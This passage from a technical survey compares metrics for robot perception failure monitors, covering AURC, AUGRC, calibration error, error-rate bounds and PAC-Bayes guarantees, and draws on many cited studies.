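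Traub and colleagues call this a failure of monotonicity, the requirement that a better classifier and a better ranking should never lead to a worse score. An invented example with 20 predictions shows how AURC can violate this requirement. Counting from the most confident prediction, the errors are at positions 1, 19 and 20 in the first ordering and at positions 11 to 14 in the second.

| | First ordering | Second ordering |
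|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| AUGRC | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| Errors accepted at 50% coverage | 1 | 0 |
| Errors accepted at 90% coverage | 1 | 4 |

The second ordering has the better AURC despite its lower accuracy and lower AUROC. The last two rows partly support this result, because a system that can reject half its inputs is safer with the second ordering, although one that must keep 90% is safer with the first. The result is clearly wrong only if AUROC is the right measure of a good ranking, and AUROC is itself insensitive to the failures that are hardest to catch.

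Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy, although subtracting the minimum AURC is meant to remove that dependence. Two predictors with random scores are equally useless, but their excess AURC is 0.020 if the classifier has a 2% error rate and 0.095 if it has a 10% error rate.

### Deriving AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC. To see why, suppose we draw two predictions at random and the monitor accepts every prediction at least as confident as the second. Because the second is drawn at random, every coverage between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so AUGRC is the probability that the first prediction is wrong and the monitor accepts it.

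This can happen in two ways. Write acc for the classifier's accuracy.

- Both predictions are wrong, with probability (1 − acc)². By symmetry, the first is the more confident in half of these cases, which contributes ½(1 − acc)².
- The first is wrong and the second is correct, with probability (1 − acc)·acc. The wrong one is the more confident with probability 1 − AUROC, because AUROC is the chance that a failure gets the higher failure score. This contributes (1 − AUROC)·acc·(1 − acc).

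Adding the two gives Traub and colleagues' formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

The derivation counts a tie as half, as AUROC does. For the eight cases, accuracy is 5/8 and AUROC is 11/15, so AUGRC is about 0.133. For both A and B it is

0.10 × 0.98 × 0.02 + ½ × 0.02² = 0.00216.

A perfect predictor would reduce AUGRC to the second term, 0.0002, while random scores would give half the error rate, 0.01. AUGRC always falls when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed, which is the monotonicity Traub and colleagues wanted.

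If two predictors predict failures of the same perception system, accuracy is the same for both, so by the formula AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. A and B, for example, tie on AUGRC because they tie on AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on diagnosing rare diseases, confirms the formula on its own data and concludes that AUGRC cannot serve as an independent check on such a comparison.

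AUGRC and AUROC can rank methods differently only when the methods change the classifier, as several in FD-Shifts do. Traub and colleagues rescored 13 methods on that benchmark's six ordinary test sets, averaging ranks over 500 random resamplings of each set. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. On one collection of everyday photographs, a method rose from seventh place to second. Without resampling, though, the best method on each test set was the same under both metrics, counting ties. The earlier finding about the simple baseline also largely held, since no method beat it in every experiment.

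### Estimating the areas from a finite test

A test set gives only an estimate of either area, and AURC is harder to estimate because it gives the most weight to the few most confident predictions. The usual estimate replaces −ln t with a sum that depends on the prediction's rank. For the most confident of 10,000 predictions, the estimated weight is 9.8, with a typical error of about 1.3, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that error. The AURC estimate still converges as the test set grows, because each prediction makes up a smaller share of it.

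Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate is biased in small samples but approaches the true AURC, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n) for n test cases. At that rate, ten times as many cases would cut the error by a factor of about 2.7. The proof does not support the faster rate printed in the abstract, √(ln n)/n, which would suggest a factor of almost 9.

They also split test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared the estimate from each batch with that from the full set. The usual estimate and a close variant became more accurate as batches grew. SELE, an approximation from earlier work, didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

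Details of the calculation can matter as much as sample size. Predictions with equal scores have no natural order, and Jaeger and colleagues found published code that ordered them arbitrarily, which adds noise. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) averages over all orders within a tie. It also shows that a common way of summing AUGRC overestimates it by the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases. With 100 test cases and 2% errors, that is 0.0001, or about 5% of the value for A and B. The overestimate is larger for classifiers with higher error rates, so the choice of method can reverse a close comparison.

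Near zero coverage, a threshold may accept no predictions, which leaves selective risk undefined. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) notes that part of the curve can then be missing. Combining test sets can also affect the AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trains and tests a classifier on five splits of its data and warns that one AURC for the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate ones. Each split has its own adjustment of the confidence scores, so a score of 0.9 can mean different things in different splits.

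### Comparing the curve with a safety budget

The share of all cases that are accepted errors is the most useful quantity here for a control loop. Multiplying it by the number of cases per hour gives the missed failures per hour, which the harm formula uses. Under the harm target in the earlier example, the robot could miss at most 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. If each test episode lasted an hour, at most one episode in a million could contain a missed failure. At its corner point, A misses a failure in 0.3% of episodes, which is 3,000 times the limit. B misses none, but its test is too small to show that it meets the limit.

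Selective risk, the error rate among accepted episodes, is the right figure if an alarm keeps the robot parked and the budget counts only the hours it runs. The choice hardly matters for A, where the two figures are 0.32% and 0.30%, but they differ by a factor of two for a robot that rejects half its episodes.

Each figure applies to one threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific questions that a model may decline to answer, reports selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC. At 80% coverage, B's risk is 0.19% and A's is 0.32%, but at 90% A has the lower risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, instead sets a limit on risk and reports the largest coverage that stays within it, using a threshold with a statistical guarantee. With a limit of 0.5% on selective risk, A could accept 94% of episodes and B 83%. With a limit of 0.1%,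 B could still accept 79%, but A could not meet the limit at any coverage.

Like AUROC, the areas hide such differences because they average over thresholds that no robot would use. A predictor with the same corner point as A would miss 30 failures and raise 490 false alarms. If those 30 failures are its most confident episodes, AURC is 0.021. If they are the least confident episodes it accepts, AURC is 0.0008, or 27 times lower. AUGRC differs by a factor of almost five. The robot misses the same 30 failures in both cases. In the second case, a slightly stricter threshold would catch them, but the robot benefits only if someone changes the threshold.

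Averages can mislead in practice too. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper on keeping classifiers from missing critical classes, warns that a method can have the better area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage and still be worse at 80%, as happened in one of its experiments. In one comparison in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score had the better AUGRC, but the other was better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen operating point, although neither difference was statistically clear.

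One fix is to restrict the area to realistic coverages, which Traub and colleagues suggest for applications where some coverages are irrelevant. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, argue that very low coverage is "not of interest to real applications". They count the excess area only from the coverage equal to the classifier's accuracy up to full coverage. In their tests on ImageNet photographs, one network had a much better excess AURC than another (0.025 compared with 0.042), but the second was slightly better over the restricted range.

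For A and B, the restricted range runs from 98% to 100% coverage. A has the smaller excess area there, 0.00015 compared with 0.00018, which reverses the ranking by full AURC. But the range includes neither monitor's corner point. The range narrows as failures become rarer, and a robot that must catch almost all failures will usually have to reject more predictions than the range allows. An engineer would have to set the range based on how many interruptions are acceptable for the robot.

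Combining accuracy and ranking in one number also lets a better perception system compensate for a worse failure predictor. On house-number photographs, Jaeger and colleagues report 96.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.929 for one classifier, and 97.3% and 0.881 for another. The AUGRC formula gives almost the same result for both, 0.0034 and 0.0035. In the running example, a perception system that failed in only 43 of 10,000 episodes would have the same AUGRC as A and B even if its failure predictor produced random numbers. Crediting the better perception system is reasonable, because fewer failures mean less harm. But an engineer who must choose a predictor for an existing system, or who expects failures to become more common in bad weather, needs accuracy and ranking reported separately.

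Finally, the curve doesn't measure harm caused by rejections. A false alarm and a caught failure reduce coverage by the same amount, and neither adds to the risk. A rejects 6.6% of episodes and B rejects 21.6%, so choosing B avoids 30 missed failures but adds 1,470 false alarms. If one missed failure in ten causes harm and a fallback after a correct alarm never does, B is safer only if fewer than one in 490 unnecessary fallbacks causes harm.

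## Calibration error of predicted failure probabilities

A failure predictor can output a probability of failure instead of an arbitrary score. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed failure rates. Of all the cases with a stated probability of 10%, one in ten must then fail, and the same must hold for every other value p:

P(failure | stated probability is p) = p.

Papers also speak of calibrating a threshold, which means choosing it from held-out data and works with any score.

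### ECE and the Brier score

Few predictions state exactly the same probability, so an evaluator sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number of predictions, f_b is the fraction of cases in the bin that failed, and p_b is the bin's average predicted probability of failure. Studies of classifiers usually compare accuracy with confidence instead. Accuracy is one minus the failure rate, and confidence is one minus the predicted probability of failure, so the gap is the same size.

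The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (p_i − y_i)².

In the running example, predictor A's suspicious group has 170 failures in 660 (25.8%), and its other group has 30 in 9,340 (0.32%). If A assigns each group its failure rate as the predicted probability, it is perfectly calibrated on the test. For B, the rates are 9.3% and 0%.

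| Stated probabilities | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every episode | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0196 |
| 0% for every episode | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0200 |
| A: 25.8% and 0.32% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.0156 |
| A: 99% and 90% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B: 9.3% and 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.0181 |

A predictor that always outputs 2% has a perfect ECE but is useless as a monitor, because it gives every episode the same probability. Changing A's probabilities to 99% and 90% makes its ECE much worse but keeps the order of the episodes, so AUROC stays at 0.90. A small ECE means little when failures are rare. The predictor in the second row gives every episode a failure probability of 0, and its ECE is only 0.02.

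The Brier score does depend on how well a predictor separates failures from non-failures. But like AUPRC, it gives A a better score than B, even though B is better at high recall.

### Better calibration with worse ranking

Calibration and ranking also come apart in trained networks. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested training methods that reduce overconfidence. One is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. Another is focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence. For a network called ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, they report:

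| Training | ECE | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 0.908 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 0.869 | 41.2% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 | 45.9% |

Mixup improved calibration but lowered AUROC by almost four points. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully certain, lowered AUROC to 0.819. Zhu and colleagues found that both methods also reduce confidence in correct predictions, so the confidence scores of correct and wrong predictions overlap more. The damage varies by threshold, and mixup slightly improved FPR95, though by little more than the spread between training runs.

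Temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw outputs by a single number, hardly changed failure prediction, even when Zhu and colleagues chose that number using the test set. With two classes, it couldn't have changed failure prediction at all, because the division keeps the confidences in the same order.

A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), extends the finding to methods designed for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) partly disagrees, arguing that calibration can help failure detection in certain tasks with suitable techniques. The evidence that failure detection can help calibration is firmer. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) restates a proof that a score which perfectly separates correct from wrong predictions can be used to rewrite a classifier's probabilities without raising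 its binned calibration error. Perfect calibration does not ensure useful ranking, because a predictor that always states 2% can be perfectly calibrated while giving every case the same score.

### How bins and sample size change ECE

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a predictor assigns a risk of 0.1% to 5,000 episodes, of which 3.9% fail, and a risk of 3.9% to another 5,000, of which 0.1% fail. If one bin covers both groups, its average predicted risk and its failure rate are both 2%, so ECE is zero. Yet the predicted risk is off by 3.8 percentage points in each group, and the predictor ranks the safer group as riskier, which gives an AUROC of about 0.26.

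Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few cases and its observed failure rate depends partly on chance. ECE counts every deviation as an error, so it is above zero on average even for a perfectly calibrated predictor. In a test of 200 episodes with a true failure risk of 2% each, a predictor that correctly outputs 2% every time would have a measured ECE of about 0.008 on average, with all episodes in one bin.

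Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating predictors whose true calibration error they knew. The usual 15 bins of equal width gave worse estimates than bins with equal numbers of cases, and the bias was largest for well-calibrated predictors. The bias also affected which of three recalibration methods they chose for ten image classifiers. Using the usual version of ECE, they chose the best method for three classifiers, compared with seven using their own version. Their version uses bins with equal numbers of cases and adds more bins as long as the observed rates keep rising from bin to bin.

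In a simulation with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a miscalibration of 2%. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. An error of 2 percentage points is as large as the failure rate in the running example.

Estimates of calibration error improve slowly with more data. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a best number of bins that grows with the cube root of the number of test cases. The estimation error shrinks with the inverse of that cube root, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias vanishes only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases, and proposes an estimate based on ranks instead. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces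 the bins with a classifier that learns the true rates from the predicted probabilities.

No estimator can fully solve the problem. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff et al., 2025) proves that a procedure can guarantee a low ECE for every possible source of data only if the resulting predictor mostly outputs a limited set of distinct values. A predictor with a few fixed risk levels meets this condition, but a network that outputs any number between 0 and 1 does not.

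### The least-cost alarm

The main use of a calibrated probability is to decide when to raise an alarm. Let a missed failure cost C_m and a false alarm C_f, and let a correct alarm cost nothing. If the probability of failure is p, staying silent costs p·C_m on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p)·C_f. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

The costs can be chances of harm. In the earlier examples, one in ten missed failures and one in 100,000 unnecessary stops caused harm, so the cost ratio is 10,000 and the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 10⁻⁴. If some failures cause harm despite an alarm, C_m is the additional chance of harm from missing a failure.

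At this threshold, predictor A would raise an alarm in every episode, because even its unsuspicious group has a risk of 0.32%. The corner point used so far is the best choice for A only if a miss is between about 3 and 310 times as bad as a false alarm. B would raise no alarms in its unsuspicious group if that group's risk is below 10⁻⁴, but 7,840 episodes without a failure are too few to show that it is.

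Ordinary bins are too coarse to show whether predictions are calibrated near a threshold of 0.01%. The lowest of 15 equal-width bins runs from 0 to 6.7%, or 667 times the threshold. If the bins instead held equal numbers of episodes, each would contain about 667 of the 10,000. Even if the true failure risk in one of them were 0.1%, ten times the threshold, that bin would contain no failures about half the time.

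ECE bounds the extra cost of acting on wrong probabilities. With costs scaled so that C_f + C_m = 1, Rossellini and colleagues prove that the expected cost per case exceeds the lowest cost achievable with the same predictions by at most the true ECE. But an ECE of 0.02 still allows an excess of 0.02 per case. When a miss costs almost 1, that is nearly the same as missing all 200 failures in 10,000 episodes. A predictor that always outputs 0% has this ECE and misses all 200, so the bound can't be much tighter. Limiting the excess to the equivalent of one miss in 10,000 episodes would require an ECE of about 0.0001.

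### A small group with a large risk

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 predictions state a risk of 0.1%, but 20% of those cases fail. The group adds

(100 / 10,000) × |0.20 − 0.001| ≈ 0.002

to ECE, although it contains 20 of the 200 failures. If the alarm threshold is 1%, which is right when a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor misses all 20. Those misses cost as much as 1,980 false alarms. Raising an alarm for the whole group would have caused 80.

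The contribution can also disappear if the other 9,900 predictions fall into the same bin and are 0.2 percentage points too high on average, because the errors then cancel and ECE is about zero. If the 100 predictions were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, even a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would miss the failures, but the group's contribution to ECE would grow by only 0.00001.

The test gives ample evidence of the problem. The group's predicted risk was 0.1%, so it should have had about 0.1 failures, but it had 20. ECE obscures this because it weights the error by the size of the group, while the harm depends on the number of failures in it.

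### Measuring the error where it matters

An alternative is maximum calibration error, the error of the worst bin. If a bin contains only the 100 predictions, this is almost 20 percentage points. But a bin with very few cases can have a similar error by chance. If five cases each have a true failure risk of 2%, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fails, which makes the observed rate at least 20%.

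An engineer who knows the threshold can check calibration only for predictions near or below it. Below the threshold, the check can be one-sided and count only failures in excess of the predicted risk, because understating a risk can lead to a miss, while overstating it leads at worst to a false alarm.

Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error for engineers who don't yet know the alarm threshold. It is the largest gap, over all intervals of predicted probabilities, between the number of failures observed and the number predicted, divided by the total number of cases. Because it checks every interval, errors in neighbouring groups can't cancel as they can within a fixed bin. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the predicted probability exceeds some threshold, its expected loss exceeds that of the best rule that never reverses the order of the predictions by at most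 twice the cutoff calibration error.

The measure still gives small groups little weight. In the masking example, the interval around 0.1% holds 1% of the predictions and contributes 0.002, as it did to ECE. Rossellini and colleagues show that bounding the error within an interval requires dividing by its share of the predictions. Here, dividing 0.002 by 1% gives a bound of 20 percentage points.

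The estimate of the cutoff error is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within about 22/√n of the true value, where n is the number of cases. For 10,000 cases that bound is 0.22, which is too large to be useful here. The constant 22 is probably larger than necessary, but even a bound of 1/√n would take 100 million cases to reach 10⁻⁴.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) criticises the cutoff error for covering only decision rules that follow the order of the predictions, and proposes a measure that covers all rules. For a monitor with a single threshold, this restriction matters less than the amount of data.

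### Monitors that overestimate on purpose

Where understating risk is dangerous, a designer can require a monitor never to do it. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) calls such a monitor cautious. For every possible sequence of observations, its risk estimate is at least as high as that of an ideal monitor, which knows the true probabilities of the system's behaviour and calculates the exact risk given the observations so far. A cautious monitor is therefore miscalibrated by design, which would raise its ECE.

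A monitor that always states 100% is cautious too, so the aim is to stay close to the ideal. Skurka and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, in which the true state, such as a vehicle's position on a runway, changes at random and the monitor receives only noisy observations of it. They learn an interval for each transition probability rather than a single number, and the interval starts wide and narrows as data arrive. The monitor then computes the highest risk possible within those intervals. Peper and colleagues use intervals similarly for TaxiNet, but to verify a system before deployment.

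The monitor is guaranteed to be conservative if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The learning procedure provably converges to the true probabilities with unlimited data if the model has the right states.

The benchmarks include an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, a robot that tracks another robot, and a game of snakes and ladders. In one version of the tracking task, the model with single estimated probabilities understated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval model almost never did. Most of the understatements were small. But in a benchmark with rarely visited states, built to show the danger, the single-estimate model rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk because it had seen too few examples. The interval model's intervals stayed wide in those states, and it overstated the risk.

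The interval monitor was not always cautious when the model left out part of the state. In a coarse version of snakes and ladders, it understated some risks considerably, and at some thresholds it missed more than the ideal monitor. On a large version of the landing task, every method's risk estimates were far from the ideal ones. This matters for robots because a designer rarely knows every variable that affects a camera's errors.

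### Predicting the chance of staying safe from images

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) tested calibrated probabilities on systems controlled directly from images. The predictor takes recent images and outputs the probability that the system will be safe a set number of steps later. A simulated racing car is safe if it stays on the track, a simulated cart if it keeps its pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical vehicle called a Donkey Car if it stays in the right-hand lane.

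Mao and colleagues compared predictors that go straight from images to a probability with others that first forecast future images or their compressed form. They trained each on one part of the data and used a second part to recalibrate it. On the racing car, the most effective recalibration was isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from stated to observed rates. For a convolutional network that predicts directly, the results include:

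| System | Steps ahead | ECE before | ECE after | Unsafe cases labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 27% |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 54% |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 | 34% |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 43% |

The last column gives the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that the network classifies as safe. Mao and colleagues call it the false positive rate because they treat safe cases as positive. Recalibration cut ECE by more than 70% in all four rows. Part of the initial calibration error may come from training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, which distorts the predicted probabilities.

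On the racing car, the calibrated ECE was almost the same at a horizon of 180 steps as at 60, while the miss rate of the yes-or-no predictions doubled. The earlier version of the study, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), concludes that well-calibrated probabilities are easier to predict than safety labels over long horizons. This is true, but a predictor can stay calibrated while becoming less informative, by moving its prediction for every image towards the average rate.

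Mao and colleagues also computed a bound on the calibration error in each bin, meant to hold 95% of the time. On test data, the bounds held in 96% to 99% of cases. They averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart and 0.063 for the Donkey Car. With a stated risk of 1% and a bound of 0.041, the actual risk could be anywhere from 0 to about 5%, which is far too coarse for a threshold of 10⁻⁴. The bounds also apply to the average over a bin, and the risk for an individual image may differ.

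### Calibrated risk in a changing environment

A closed-loop risk calculation needs probabilities, which a ranking doesn't provide. If a car speeds up and a missed failure becomes twice as harmful, an engineer can use the formula to recompute the threshold for a calibrated predictor, but would need test data to find the new threshold for an uncalibrated score. Summing a calibrated predictor's probabilities over all cases without an alarm also gives the expected number of missed failures, which the harm formula multiplies by p.

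Calibration per frame isn't enough to determine the risk for a whole episode, which also depends on how failures cluster in time, as with false alarms. If the failure risk is 10⁻⁴ in each of 1,800 frames, the risk for the episode could be anywhere from 0.01% to 18%. The predictor has to output the risk for the period over which the robot would act on the prediction.

Calibration on average also does not imply calibration in each situation. Suppose a robot spends half its episodes in daylight, where perception fails in 0.1% of them, and half in darkness, where it fails in 3.9%. A predictor that always outputs 2% is calibrated overall, but its prediction is 20 times the actual failure rate in daylight and about half the actual rate in darkness. If the robot then works only at night, the overall failure rate rises to 3.9%, and the predictor is no longer calibrated even on average.

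A change in prevalence alone can make a calibrated predictor miscalibrated. When 2,000 of the 10,000 episodes fail instead of 200, and A's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, the failure rates in its two groups rise to 81% and 3.8%. A's predicted probabilities stay at 25.8% and 0.32%, so its ECE rises from zero to 0.14, while its AUROC remains 0.90. Multiplying the predicted odds of failure in each group by 12.25, the factor by which the overall odds have risen, corrects the probabilities, but this requires knowing the new prevalence. A robot that has just driven into fog has no labelled failures from which to estimate it.

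Fog also changes the images, so a given score from the predictor may no longer correspond to the same probability of failure. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which calibration methods generally did worse under changed conditions. In Mao and colleagues' study, the networks that judge whether an image shows a safe state also did worse on 500 forecast images that differed strongly from the training data. The share of unsafe images labelled safe rose from 0.4% to 53% on the racing car and from 2.7% to 18% on the Donkey Car.

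Mao and colleagues reduced these shares to 7% and 9% by adapting the network to each new image without labels. The adaptation makes the network's predictions for several altered copies of the image more consistent and confident. It rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right, so the lower miss rates don't show that the adapted probabilities are calibrated.

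## Showing from finite data that the error rates are low

Predictor B caught all 200 failures in its test, but a monitor that misses 1% of failures would also catch all 200 in about one of every seven such tests. Catching every failure therefore only puts an upper limit on the miss rate. More failures in the test would lower that limit, but a robot whose perception seldom fails produces few of them.

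### Counting failures without a miss

Suppose each failure has the same probability m of going unnoticed, independently of the others. The probability of catching all n failures is then (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For B the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. That is 150 times the miss rate of 10⁻⁴ that the harm target in the earlier example permits.

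| Failures caught without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Operating time at one failure per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 5,900 hours |
| 200 | 1.5% | 20,000 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 29,900 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 299,500 hours |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% | about 3 million hours |

A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need about four months to collect three million hours. During that time nobody could change the perception system, and someone would have to find every failure afterwards, including those that raised no alarm.

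The monitor would also have to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. With a true miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of catching all 30,000 failures. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would then need about 47,000 failures. Predictor A missed 30 of 200 failures, so its measured miss rate is 15% and the upper bound is about 20%.

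The 95% confidence level applies to one planned test of one monitor. If a team tries ten monitors that each miss 1% of failures, and tests each on its own set of 299 failures, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team would then need to retest any monitor that passed on new failures to confirm the result.

The false-alarm rate is far easier to bound than the miss rate, because data from correct perception is plentiful. In the earlier example, one false alarm per 100 hours was enough to cause all the harm the target allows. An engineer can show that the rate is below this limit with 300 hours of correct perception and no false alarms, which is a ten-thousandth of the time needed for the miss rate.

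### Why frames are not separate trials

Neighbouring frames are correlated, so they should not be counted as independent trials. Suppose a test contains 200 failures, each lasting three seconds at 30 frames a second, and the monitor catches the failure in all 18,000 frames. If the frames of each failure are all caught or all missed together, the test contains only 200 independent trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is still 3/200, or 1.5%. Treating every frame as an independent trial would wrongly lower the bound to 3/18,000, or about 0.017%.

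Episodes can depend on one another in the same way. Suppose the 200 failures come from ten days of testing, and the monitor's success depends entirely on the light that day. The test then has only ten independent trials. Even if the monitor succeeds on all ten days, the upper bound on the share of days when it fails is still 26%. Spreading the test over more days, sites and seasons can therefore add more evidence than recording more failures on the same days.

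### Two small robot tests

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checks a written rule that the detector must keep reporting any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

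Yang and Wang give a 95% interval of 0 to 3.6% for the false-alarm rate, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%. Their upper limit is higher because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the upper limit alone holds with 97.5% confidence. For the miss rate, two misses in 31 failures give a measured rate of 6.5% and a one-sided upper bound of 19%.

These bounds also apply only to the mixture of scenarios in the simulator. In both misses, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover that kind of error. The monitor might miss such failures every time, so its miss rate on a real road would depend on how often they occur there. The monitor raised no false alarms in clear visibility, but false alarms are least likely in those conditions.

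AUROC estimates are also imprecise in small trials. Ahmed and colleagues tested monitors on a physical robot arm that puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. Eleven attempts failed and eight succeeded. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.84 and caught eight of the failures with one false alarm. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.09, so a 95% interval for the AUROC would run from roughly 0.66 to 1. That range includes both barely useful and perfect predictors. Counting the errors gives upper bounds of 56% on the miss rate and 47% on the false-alarm rate.

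Even these bounds are generous, because the trial was too small for a separate test set. Ahmed and colleagues scored each attempt with a monitor fitted to all the others, so the 19 results come from 19 slightly different monitors. They attribute the modest AUROCs to short recordings rather than to the number of attempts. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

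How precisely an AUROC can be estimated also depends on the shape of the ROC curve. With 200 failures and 9,800 sound episodes, A's AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.025, while B's has a margin of about 0.004. A's margin is wider because its 30 hard failures lower the average sharply, and another sample could easily have contained more or fewer of them.

### A guarantee from the training runs

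Estimating a predictor's error rates by counting its errors requires failures that were not used to train it. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) instead derives a guarantee from runs that are also used for training. In this study, a failure means that the robot fails its task, for example when a drone hits an obstacle. The study treats the network that flies the drone as a black box.

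Each run takes place in a new environment, such as a new arrangement of obstacles, and counts as one data point. A failed run is a true positive if the predictor warns at any step before the failure, and a miss if it doesn't. A successful run is a false alarm if the predictor warns even once. The images within a run depend on one another, but the outcomes of separate runs are independent if the environments are drawn independently. Standard learning theory therefore applies to whole runs.

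The theory is PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It works with a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single one. The engineer fixes a first distribution, the prior, without using the N runs that will support the guarantee. Training on those runs then produces a second distribution, the posterior, and each new environment gets a predictor drawn at random from it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of runs, the posterior satisfies

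expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

The error here is the share of all runs that end in a miss or a false alarm. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. A predictor that has memorised its training runs usually ends up far from the prior, so a low training error does not by itself guarantee a low bound. Because the inequality holds for every posterior at once, Farid and colleagues can train the predictor by minimising the bound directly.

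The last term shrinks slowly. With 10,000 runs and δ = 5%, it is at least 0.020, even if training doesn't change the distribution. Reducing it to 10⁻⁴ would take about 700 million runs. In other versions of the theorem, the term shrinks faster when the training error is close to zero, but the predictors in this study were wrong in about one run in ten.

### How minimising total error can produce silence

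When failures are rare and training minimises the total number of errors, the best predictor may be one that never warns. Farid and colleagues show this with a hypothetical robot that observes a number o but not a second number ε. Both are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the robot fails when o + ε is at least a threshold c.

A predictor that minimises total error warns only when failure is more likely than success, which happens when o exceeds c. When c = 0, half of all runs fail. The predictor misses a quarter of the failures and warns on a quarter of the successes. When c = 1, 12.5% of runs fail, and the predictor never warns because o cannot exceed 1.

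| Limit c | Runs that succeed | Total error | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |

The total error halves while the miss rate rises to 100%. More data would not help, because this predictor already has the lowest possible total error. Minimising total error sets the alarm threshold at a failure probability of 50%, far above the 10⁻⁴ that was right for the robot in the harm example.

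### Separate bounds for misses and false alarms

Farid and colleagues therefore also train predictors on a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) · miss rate + λ · false-alarm rate,

where a smaller λ gives misses more weight. Setting λ to 0 after training gives a bound on the miss rate alone, and setting it to 1 gives a bound on the false-alarm rate.

The ordinary theorem doesn't cover this sum, because computing a miss rate requires dividing by the share of runs that fail, which is itself estimated from the same data. Farid and colleagues replace that share with a lower limit that holds with high probability. The resulting bound adds two terms to the measured error. One reflects uncertainty about how common failures are, and the other is the earlier square root, divided, for the miss rate, by the lower limit on the share of failures.

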